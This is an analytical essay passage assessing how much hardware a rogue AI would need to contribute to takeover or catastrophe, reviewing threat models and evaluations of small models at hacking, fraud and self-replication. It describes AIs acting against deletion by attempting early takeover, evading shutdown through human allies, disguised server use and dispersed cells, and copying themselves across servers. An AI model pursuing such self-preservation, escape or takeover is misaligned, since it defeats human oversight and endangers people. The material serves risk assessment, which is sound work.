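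AI companies have set similar thresholds. *The Loss of Control Playbook* quotes Anthropic's from 2025, a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Google DeepMind's threshold depended on whether AI had already made progress substantially faster. METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI, but both attribute a substantial share of it to AI, so a threshold like Google DeepMind's may be reached soon.

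Some people treat this as the decisive threshold because they expect whoever reaches it first, even by a little, to get further ahead until nobody can catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out their reasoning, which is that once AIs do the research, the pace depends only on how good the best AIs are at it. The argument is usually about rival countries and companies, but it would apply equally to a rogue AI that reached the threshold first.

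Automated research produces a more capable AI, but that AI still has to act in the world to take over. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AIs could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman at everything. Even a generally superhuman AI might have to wait for laboratory experiments, new supply chains and regulators.

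Data centers matter most for self-improvement. Greenblatt's formula implies that an escaped model with little compute for experiments would struggle to improve itself, unless it found something like the method Byrnes expects, which researchers could test on a few GPUs.

A model that never escapes runs on the best hardware in the world, and its developer pays for the electricity. Ngo worries more about these models than about escaped ones, because people will deliberately run millions of them on sensitive work, including the research that produces their successors.

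### Overpowering institutions

An AI that could outplan and overpower the world's governments, armies and companies could, by definition, take over. In the best-known version of this scenario, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI far better than any human at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design waits to act until nobody can stop it. Ngo agrees that superintelligences spreading from machine to machine would be terrible.

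Nobody knows what hardware an AI would need to take over. If Byrnes is right, a gaming graphics card might be enough for a mind at von Neumann's level, but it doesn't follow that one such mind could defeat everybody else.

The ability to carry out a takeover alone is too high a threshold for danger, because an AI could contribute to a takeover without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people can lose control of AIs that don't surpass humans in every field, if those AIs run at a large enough scale or are allowed to influence important decisions.

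An AI might also attempt a takeover before it is capable enough to succeed. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expects to be deleted may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, and that it may overestimate itself. A developer that replaces its models every few months gives each model a reason to act early. Most such attempts would presumably fail, but a failed attempt could still kill many people.

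### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argued in an earlier essay that AIs wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to defeat them, because there could be so many. The essay supposes that someone trains the first AI able to do any job a human could do remotely, around 2036, using 10^30 operations. If each copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s, then

10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

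of work. The computing that trained the AI could thus run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more machines and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

Karnofsky accepts that people could unplug the servers, and that this is a problem for the AIs because most of them would be concentrated at a few sites. They would need somewhere safe from shutdown. They might persuade or pay human allies to rent property in their own names, or make a company's servers look busy with ordinary work while using them for something else. Once the AIs had enough weapons or hostages of some kind, people might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

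This lowers the ability each copy needs, from outwitting everyone to doing a skilled job, but it raises the number of copies, and H(t) covers all of them. The earlier estimate for a 10-trillion-parameter model was 140 agents per rack, so 300 million copies would fill more than 2 million racks. Those racks would cost nearly $20 trillion, and Nvidia would need almost 180 years to ship them at 1,000 a month. Smaller models would need much less hardware, but running one copy per gaming card would still take 300 million cards.

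With today's numbers, Karnofsky's method gives far fewer AI copies than he estimated. A model with 1.3 trillion active parameters needs 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s to write 10 tokens a second, Cannell's figure for the speed of human thought. The computing used in a training run of 10^26 operations could run about 120,000 copies at that speed for a year. That many skilled workers who never sleep could do a great deal, but humans would still far outnumber them.

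In Karnofsky's main scenario, people build the hardware because the AIs running on it are profitable. The danger comes from AIs in data centers across the economy, so a home computer hardly matters. In a second scenario, people restrict human-level AI to a small part of the world's hardware. One AI then hacks into a few servers, makes some copies of itself, recruits allies and earns enough to rent more servers. It might start on a small amount of hardware, but to win it has to grow, mostly on machines that belong to other people.

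The argument also assumes that the copies cooperate. One commenter on the essay thought even a small difference in goals might break up an alliance between two powerful AIs. Another pointed out that most methods AIs could use to trust each other would also help their overseers. For example, if the AIs plot by email, a human can read the messages or pretend to be one of them. Karnofsky replied that nobody knows how much the AIs' goals would overlap, but that overlap seems reasonably likely if developers build them all in similar ways. Copies of a single model would presumably agree most easily.

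### Absolute and relative capability

Even if a gaming PC can run a mind as good as von Neumann's, an optimist can argue that a data center could run a far better one, or a hundred thousand such minds at once. As long as responsible people control the data centers, the small AI would always face a stronger opponent. On this view, the danger threshold depends on the best models available, so a fixed level of ability on a home machine becomes less threatening every year.

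Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* gives a theoretical version of this. Suppose unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Humans could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, every group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep about 99% of the influence over the future.

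The result depends on everyone growing at the same rate. If the AI's resources grow k times as fast as the humans' each year, then after t years

AI's share ÷ humans' share = (1 ÷ 99) × k^t

With k = 1, the AI stays at 1%. With k = 1.5, it passes half after a little over 11 years, and with k = 0.5, it falls to 0.03% after five years. Ngo in effect argues that k would be below 1 for a rogue AI, because a hunted AI with little hardware can't grow as fast as a company with a lot.

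Byrnes's point that starting a pandemic takes an absolute level of skill is a reply to this argument. Byrnes thinks one or a few AIs at von Neumann's level could probably make and release a new deadly virus, and that humans can't usefully copy that strategy. An AI that needs no food or air may be better off after a pandemic, but 99 groups of people who each released one would not be. The biology also favors the attacker. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while each dose of vaccine has to be manufactured, delivered and injected.

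For the optimist to be right, the strongest models also have to be working on defense. Byrnes thinks they may well not be, and compares the situation to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more contagious or deadlier to study them. Plenty of smart people and powerful institutions could have banned it by early 2023, when Byrnes was writing. Most weren't trying, some had tried and failed, and a few were making the problem worse. Having a better AI than everyone else doesn't by itself fix any of these problems.

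Pilz and colleagues are more hopeful about defense but attach several conditions. The defender's lead is largest against individuals with little computing power and smaller against a state or a careless company. AI developers may not build defenses unless governments pay them to. An AI that protects a network may need access to all of it and permission to act without human approval, which creates new risks. If developers can't control their most advanced models, they can't safely use them for defense.

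Computer security is probably the strongest case for optimism. One LessWrong author expects that weaker AIs won't be able to breach targets that frontier models have repeatedly attacked and patched, and forecasts that rogue AIs will never control more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI. The author makes an exception if regulators stop defenders from using frontier models.

A commenter who works in security was less confident that anyone would do the patching. The commenter estimated that two out of three companies couldn't hold off a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks, even after allowing for clients' tendency to call once they are in trouble. Hospitals were among the worst, and a defense that exists in a data center would do little for them if they hadn't installed it.

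Hjalmar Wijk, who has helped design tests of how well AI agents can operate on their own, argued in a LessWrong comment that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to eliminate completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. They could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, have deliveries sent through intermediaries, or set up fake startups, and they could run small clusters in ordinary office buildings. If they split into dozens or hundreds of cells with different security habits, finding one wouldn't lead investigators to the rest. Governments have often failed to stamp out insurgencies and hacker networks organized this way.

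Wijk did not think such AIs could get 5% of the world's AI chips, or enough to compete with a well-funded company. The world could shut them out of most of the supply, and their position would worsen as manufacturers and governments tracked new chips more closely. Wijk also thought that a takeover would require much more ability, many more resources, or AIs that people had already put in key positions, for example in the military.

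Ngo argued in the same thread that it would be relatively easy to stop rogue AIs from paying for computing, and that they would be easier to spot the more work they did. Another participant reported renting three eight-chip servers the week before without any identity check.

Wijk's view fits the evidence best. He agrees with the optimist about competition and with the pessimist about the off switch. A persistent but weak population of rogue AIs could also matter indirectly. One commenter worried that if the labs agreed to slow down, rogue AIs might overtake them. Ngo answered that a world able to agree on a big slowdown could also agree to cut off most of the rogue AIs' computing. The commenter accepted that this would reduce the risk, but still guessed that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work.

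### One machine in two worlds

How dangerous a model is depends partly on the defenses around it. Suppose a model with the scientific skill Byrnes has in mind runs on a workstation in somebody's house, while much larger models run in data centers. It could do less harm if companies that sell DNA check every order, hospitals and utilities let the larger models test and repair their software, and cloud providers know who their customers are than if the larger models write advertisements and code and nobody has paid for these defenses.

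Suppose the model attempts a deadly pandemic, and that each attempt has a 10% chance of success in the undefended world and a 0.1% chance in the defended one. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% in the undefended world and 1% in the defended one. The optimist is right that defenses greatly reduce the risk, but a thousand attempts in the defended world raise the chance to 63%. The formula treats the attempts as independent, so it overstates the risk if defenders learn from each failure. Even so, one success is enough for a catastrophe, and a model that anyone can run at home may get many attempts.

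A takeover is harder because many things have to go right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) makes a similar point about loss of control, which would require AIs to combine several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. The report judged this to be beyond the systems of the time. Suppose the AI has to stay hidden, get money, gain allies or machines, disable its opponents and then keep the power on. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 3% chance. If defenses cut each step to 10%, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000. The AI's real odds would be better than that because it can retry a step if it fails unnoticed, but it has to avoid getting caught every time.

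The optimist's argument is therefore much stronger against takeover than against catastrophe. In the defended world, a model on a home machine would have to beat larger models at one step after another, which pushes H(t) for a takeover up toward the hardware those models use. The size of the data-center models makes no difference in the undefended world, because the home model has no competition there.

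A catastrophe could also remove the advantage that defenders get from having larger models. If a pandemic killed or scattered the people who run the power grid and the data centers, those models would shut down before an AI running on a workstation with a few solar panels did. The shutdown would not put the smaller AI in control of anything, but it would remove most of what had been stopping it.

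## What small models can already do

A model on a home machine would need several skills to contribute to a takeover, and researchers have tested a few of them directly. Most of the tests involve finding flaws in software or copying a model to another computer. "Small" here means up to about 40 billion parameters, the most a top gaming card can hold at 4 bits per parameter. Some researchers use the word for models ten times that size.

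### Finding flaws in software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organizations because it considered the model too good at hacking to release widely. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The best-known was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an outsider take complete control of some machines.

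The security firm AISLE then tested whether cheaper models could find the same flaw. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the company took the one function that contained the flaw, added some information about how the function fits into the program, and asked eight models to look for weaknesses. Each model got a single question and no tools, and all eight found the flaw.

The smallest of the eight models was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active. At 4.8 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up 12 GB. Qwen3 32B and Google's Gemma 4 31B would also fit on a gaming graphics card. Others, such as DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion parameters, are too large.

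A second flaw from Anthropic's announcement had been in another operating system, OpenBSD, for 27 years. It was much harder to spot because doing so takes careful reasoning about what happens when very large numbers overflow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b explained it fully. That model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, but all 120 billion together take up about 72 GB of memory, too much for a gaming card. None of the three smaller models explained the flaw fully, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust.

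After AISLE published these results, a reader gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated the check three times per model. gpt-oss-20b was wrong every time, Qwen3 32B once, and gpt-oss-120b never. A model that reports a flaw in any code will pass a test in which all the code is faulty, so the original eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it looks.

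The main criticism was that AISLE had already done the hard part by picking one function out of millions of lines of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the test to asking someone how a lockpick might work instead of having them make one and try it. Fort accepts that the models would do no better, and probably worse, if they had to start from a whole codebase.

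*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, another security company, describes a more realistic test of the same two flaws. Semgrep gave five models the entire file and asked each model to find the vulnerability eight times for each flaw. The models named the right function as their main finding and explained part of the problem in only one of 40 attempts at the OpenBSD flaw and two of 40 at the FreeBSD flaw. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty FreeBSD function, the three leading closed models identified the flaw in all 24 attempts.

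This shows how much knowing where to look helps, but not that small models are worse than large ones at working that out. Semgrep didn't test any small models, and the large ones mostly failed. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, never found the OpenBSD flaw in the full file.

AISLE had answered the general criticism a few days earlier with a program that scans whole codebases. Fort explains in *System Over Model* that the program passes each file separately to a cheap model. The model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it. It then uses the briefing to look for flaws, and several rounds of review are meant to weed out false alarms.

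AISLE ran the scanner on the core of FreeBSD, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. After ten hours, the scanner had flagged hundreds of possible bugs. AISLE's researchers examined the best 30 to 40 with help from AI coding assistants and found that several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that seems to be about 26 years old. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100.

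However, the model that scanned FreeBSD was GPT-5.4-nano, a closed model whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. AISLE tried open models only on single files that it knew contained a flaw:

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Raised no alarm on the repaired file | Found the 26-year-old bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

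The scanner handles each file separately, so a model that finds a flaw in one file should also find it during a full scan. AISLE did not measure how many false alarms the small models would raise in the other files. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of 35,000 files, somebody would have to check 350 reports. AISLE also tried the scanner on 15 flaws that the company had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the models reliably detected only a handful.

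Even with weaker models, AISLE's scanner got better results from whole files than Semgrep did, probably because it used a briefing, review rounds and instructions written for this type of flaw. Semgrep also concluded that models do better when other software first picks out suspicious code.

Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion. AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model inside it. Semgrep sells code scanners. But AISLE published its scanner and its models' answers, so others can check the results.

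### Turning a flaw into an attack

After finding a flaw, an attacker also has to exploit it by working out an input that makes the faulty program do something useful to the attacker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on finding flaws and on exploiting them, and came to a different conclusion about each.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

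It was unclear how much better Mythos was than older models at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organizations in May 2026 were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

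The evidence for small models is therefore strongest for the skill in which the frontier's lead is least clear. In AISLE's tests, the models could explain why the FreeBSD flaw was dangerous and sketch an attack. But a real attack had to fit into much less space than it seemed to need, and none of the models thought of the method Mythos had used to get around that limit. Some suggested other methods, which AISLE did not test. Fort thinks tools and repeated attempts would narrow the gap.

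A rogue AI might not need such difficult attacks, because many computers have simple flaws their owners never fixed. If the AI had to break into well-defended systems, the difference between sketching an attack and making one work would matter a lot.

### Fraud and propaganda

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, looks at harms that need much less skill. Puri collected the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, Puri recorded a size near the small end of the range for models that beat a given average score. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

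That is close to the 11-fold fall per year found for reasoning tests. But the best model in the collection averaged only 52%, so Puri's figure applies to fairly weak models. Some of their developers had also probably tuned them to the tests.

Puri then estimated the computing power that four kinds of campaign would take with models of up to 30 billion parameters. Three are based on particular cases:

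- In 2015, fraudsters posing as employees of the technology company Ubiquiti took more than $46 million. Puri assumed about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks.
- In a campaign about Brexit, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks.
- An app released in 2019 made fake nude pictures from ordinary photos, and criminals have used it for blackmail. Puri assumed about 100,000 images.

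The fourth is a phone scam in which the computer imitates the voice of someone the victim knows. It has to transcribe what the victim says, write a reply and speak it, all within a second or two.

Puri measured how much work one graphics processor did to produce a piece of text, sound or image, then multiplied by the size of each campaign. A single older NVIDIA data-center chip or Apple desktop chip could handle most of the estimated workloads. Ten of the NVIDIA chips, which cost a few thousand dollars secondhand, would be enough for even the largest.

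The propaganda campaign shows why so little hardware is needed. Suppose a 30-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, the top of Puri's range. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 6 × 10^17 operations. A gaming card sustaining 10^14 FLOP/s would finish them in under two hours, well within the campaign's two weeks.

Puri did not carry out any of the campaigns. The estimates show that the hardware would be sufficient if the models were good enough, but Puri says nobody has fully proved that they are. As some evidence that they can persuade people, Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. For the email campaign, Puri also assumes that the fraudsters already control accounts inside the company.

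These campaigns steal money, humiliate people or spread false claims, and a human chooses the victims and collects the profits. Even a very successful one leaves governments, police and companies in place to respond, so none of them is a takeover. But a rogue AI could use the same skills to get money or deceive people into helping it, and by Puri's estimates it would not need a data center to do so.

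Stricter hardware limits would not help much here. Puri estimates that ordinary work such as predicting protein shapes takes more computing than any of the campaigns. A limit low enough to prevent the campaigns would also prevent a lot of legitimate research.

### Copying itself to another machine

Small models have come closest to behaving like a rogue AI in tests of self-replication, where a model tries to start a working copy of itself on another computer. Self-replication alone is probably not enough for a takeover.

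The first widely reported successes at self-replication came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), researchers told two open-weight models to replicate themselves in ten trials each. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) extended the test to 32 models, and 11 of them replicated themselves at least once. Qwen2.5 32B succeeded in 70% of its attempts. The smallest successful model had about 14 billion parameters. It succeeded in three out of ten attempts according to the paper's detailed results, but the introduction gives 10% for that size.

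The researchers made the task easier by giving each model a password for a service that would start a second computer with a powerful GPU, so the model didn't have to break in, earn money or hide. It still had to copy its own files, install missing software, and start a copy that answered messages. These are routine jobs for a system administrator, but models sometimes fail at them.

*RepliBench*, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides replication into four parts: obtaining the weights, getting money or computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running while people try to regain control. AISI tested seven frontier models on 20 groups of tasks. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks.

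The models were good at renting computers and sending cryptocurrency, but all of them failed a check that required a convincing fake identity document. They also had trouble setting up copies of themselves that would keep running. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI still found the leading models better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" and had no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously.

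Success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to a 2026 Palisade Research paper that cites AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These results are for frontier models, so they do not show what a model running on a gaming PC could do. But any of these tasks that were hard for frontier models in 2025 were probably hard for small models too.

Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) removed the biggest shortcut in the Fudan tests by requiring the model to break into the second computer before copying itself there. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests.

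| Model | Total parameters | Successes, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | 29 of 36 (81%) |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. Qwen3.6-27B refused the task 11 times. Counting those refusals as failures would lower its success rate to 27%, but someone who controls the weights can train the model not to refuse.

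The researchers also tried a chain of copies, starting with one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy then did so to one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, after which the researchers stopped it.

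This test also made the task easier for the models. Each server had one simple flaw, no defenses, and login details stored where a successful intruder could find them. The researchers told the model which server to attack, and each server had a GPU large enough to run the copy. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle on the real internet would probably be finding such machines, because few servers have suitable GPUs.

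Whether copies would spread depends on that obstacle as well as on the success rate. On average, each copy produces

new copies = suitable machines it finds before someone removes it × chance of success on each

and the population grows only if this is more than one. At the 33% measured in the test, a copy would have to find more than three suitable machines. If real defenses cut the rate to 1%, it would have to find more than a hundred.

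At 4.8 bits per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes about 16 GB, so it should fit on a gaming GPU. Air and colleagues note that the model is small enough for consumer hardware, but they ran it on an A100, a data-center GPU with 80 GB. Storing the weights less precisely might lower its success rate.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a November test in which researchers asked models to write a tiny new language model that could copy itself. Five of nine flagship models wrote one whose offspring could also reproduce, as did Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. None of the 18 models the researchers ran on their own machines at 4 bits succeeded, and the paper concludes that models small enough to run locally can't yet do this. That seems too strong, because both successful open models would fit on a gaming card at 4 bits, though they might fail once compressed.

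### Long tasks

All of these tests are short compared with a takeover, which might take months and would go wrong in ways nobody had planned for.

Even in the Palisade runs, failures at each step added up. Qwen3.6-27B got login details for the target in 28 of its 48 attempts, started the copying process in 27 of those, and ended up with a working copy in 16. The success rate is therefore

0.58 × 0.96 × 0.59 ≈ 0.33

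At that rate, three copies in a row, as in the chain across continents, would succeed in only about one out of 27 attempts. At 81% per copy, Claude Opus 4.6 would manage three in a row more than half the time. Some of the small models' failures happened because the model ran out of room for text or a file transfer took too long, and better software around the model could fix those.

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared 16 open-weight models with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. The open models had 0.27 billion to 32 billion parameters, so they would all fit on a gaming graphics card. The 30 tasks ranged from following an instruction to making a plan that satisfied several constraints. The models had simple tools for looking things up, checking conditions and submitting answers.

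Overall, the best small model, Gemma 4 26B, tied with GPT-5 at about 60%. On the longest tasks, it never succeeded, while GPT-5 succeeded 10% of the time. Another small model, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3, did better than GPT-5 on those tasks, at 16%, but the difference could be chance. Even the longest tasks allowed only about ten steps, and both GPT-5 and the small models usually failed them. These results are consistent with small models falling further behind as tasks get longer, but they don't show how far behind they would be over a day's work.

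*AutoLab* (2026) used a harder set of 36 research and engineering tasks, in which a model has to keep improving its own solution. Claude Opus 4.6 came first by a wide margin. Gemini 3.1 Pro was second with an average score of 0.50, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.46. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.37, just below the far larger V4 Pro at 0.38.

The paper calls V4 Flash small, but it uses "small" for models with under 400 billion parameters. At 4.8 bits per parameter, the weights would take less than 240 GB, so a 512 GB Mac Studio could run it but a gaming graphics card couldn't. Some of the leader's advantage seems to come from persistence. In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.6 took 57 steps and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 12.

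In hacking, the gap does seem wider on long tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI had tested, was 4 months behind the closed frontier on short exercises and almost 7 months behind on simulated attacks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and they include no active defenders. GLM-5.2 is also one of the largest open models, so a model that fits on a gaming card would presumably be further behind.

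Frontier models have improved since the ones GLM-5.2 matched. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed a second AISI simulation in 3 out of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

The most widely used measure of how well AIs handle long tasks is of little use for assessing small models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a human expert. METR added gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and its list of updates through May 2026 includes no other open model that small since then. METR considers its figures above 16 hours unreliable, so even for the best models it can't yet measure projects that take a person weeks.

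### How much of a takeover this covers

There is good evidence that small models can gain control of machines, which is one of the steps in a takeover. A 27-billion-parameter model can break into a poorly protected computer, copy itself there and leave the copy to carry on. Models of 20 to 32 billion parameters can also find some real flaws in important software when another program organizes the search. Models this small have not been shown to be able to turn a difficult new flaw into a working attack or find suitable targets on the open internet.

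The evidence on getting money and allies is weaker. Small models can probably write convincing scams, but in RAND's scenarios, people run the campaigns. None of these studies had a small model earn money and pay for its own computing. Small models' ability to stay hidden for long is also unproven, and even frontier models had trouble keeping copies running in AISI's 2025 tests.

These studies offer no evidence on whether small models could carry out the remaining steps, which are disabling opponents and keeping the power on without people. They also did not test whether a small model could help someone make a biological weapon, which may be the most important omission for people who worry about catastrophes more than takeovers.

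H(t) may already be as low as one good gaming card if the danger threshold is self-copying, at least where targets are easy and have GPUs. To meet a threshold of serious contribution to a takeover, a model would have to carry out many such steps over weeks while people tried to stop it, and nobody has shown that any model on a gaming card can do that.

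## What scattered hardware can run

The small models in those tests each ran on one card or one server. Dispersed hardware also includes home PCs with a lot of ordinary memory, large workstations, and groups of machines that could share the work, so it may be able to run models with far more than 40 billion parameters. Once a model fits in memory, its speed depends mostly on how quickly the machines can read that memory.

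### The speed rule

To produce a token, a computer has to read every active parameter from memory. For a single text, therefore,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

where bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. An RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 TB per second. A 30-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token takes 15 GB at exactly 4 bits each, so the card can produce at most 1,800 ÷ 15 = 120 tokens a second. At 4.8 bits per parameter the limit is 100, still ten times Cannell's figure for the speed of human thought. Real speeds are lower, because the card also has to read the working memory for the text so far.

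The rule also explains why some models run tolerably on a PC whose graphics card can't hold them. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b takes about 72 GB, which fits in the ordinary memory of a PC that has 96 GB. That memory is cheap but delivers only about 100 GB per second. Because the model is sparse, it uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token. The PC therefore reads about 3 GB per token and can produce up to 33 tokens a second. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the limit would be 1.4 tokens a second.

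Such a PC is much worse at reading long texts. Processing 100,000 tokens with this model takes about 10^15 operations. An ordinary processor doing 10^12 operations a second needs 17 minutes, while a graphics card doing 10^14 needs 10 seconds. PC owners therefore often let the card do as much of the arithmetic as possible and leave most of the weights in ordinary memory. The difference would matter more for an agent that keeps opening new files than for someone asking short questions.

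Large workstations have plenty of memory and can read it fairly quickly. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It takes up about 400 GB, so it fits on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. The 2025 Mac Studio reads about 800 GB of memory per second, which allows up to 36 tokens per second.

Almost any PC with a big enough disk could technically run a frontier model, but very slowly. Suppose the model has 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active, as in Nesov's estimate for 2026. Each token would require reading 780 GB from the disk. At 7 GB per second, a fast disk would take nearly two minutes per token, or about 31 hours for a 1,000-token answer.

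These limits all apply to a card working on one text at a time. When a card works on several texts at once, it reads the weights once for all of them. For example, ten agents could share a 30-billion-parameter model on a single gaming card, the RTX 5090, each with 10,000 tokens of working memory. The weights take 18 GB and the working memory 10 GB. The card can read all 28 GB about 64 times a second and produce one token per agent each time, for a total of up to 640 tokens a second.

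### Splitting one model across the internet

A model that is too large for one machine can run on several. Each machine holds some consecutive layers, puts the current token's intermediate results through them, and sends the outcome to the next machine. The first machine can't start on the next token until the last one has finished with this one. If sending the results from one home to another takes 50 milliseconds, 20 machines in sequence need at least

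20 × 0.05 seconds = 1 second per token

Twenty RTX 5090s have 640 GB of memory in total, just enough for a trillion-parameter model. At one token a second, a 1,000-token answer would take 17 minutes and a 20,000-token chain of reasoning more than five hours. A 10-trillion-parameter model would need about 200 cards and 10 seconds per token, so the same chain of reasoning would take more than two days.

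Petals, a research system that Alexander Borzunov and colleagues released in 2022, let volunteers run large models together by contributing their graphics cards over the internet. It ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, at about one token a second. Later versions reached up to 6 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and up to 4 with Falcon 180B. That is fast enough for a chat but slow for an agent that has to read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens.

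Software can recover some of the lost time. A small model on the first machine can predict the next several tokens, and the large model can check them in one trip through the chain. If the large model accepts an average of four tokens per trip, the speed quadruples. Unreliable machines are a separate problem. If each home computer is available 99% of the time, all 20 are available 82% of the time, and all 200 only 13%. Petals addressed this by storing the same layers on several machines, which takes more hardware.

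A long chain is less wasteful when it handles many texts at once, because each machine can work on one text while the others work on the rest. One LessWrong commenter calculated the throughput of a 10-trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits and split across 20 servers with eight H100s each. Each server would pass on about 32 kilobytes per token, so a connection carrying 1 GB per second could handle about 30,000 tokens a second. Even at half that rate, the chips would do 20 to 25% of the arithmetic they are capable of. The commenter judged such a connection borderline but probably good enough.

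Working memory would probably limit this arrangement before the connection did. The 20 servers have 12.8 TB of memory, and the weights take 10 TB. At 0.2 MB per token, the remaining 2.8 TB can hold 1,400 texts of 10,000 tokens each, or only 28 agents with 500,000 tokens each. If the servers were in different cities, the model could add no more than about one token a second to each text. A rogue AI could do a lot of slow thinking this way, which might suit planning or research but not a fight with defenders who respond within minutes.

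Home connections are much slower than 1 GB per second. At 32 kilobytes per token, a home that can upload 2.5 MB per second could pass on about 80 tokens a second across all the texts being processed. A new 100,000-token document would take more than 20 minutes to pass on.

### Several machines in one room

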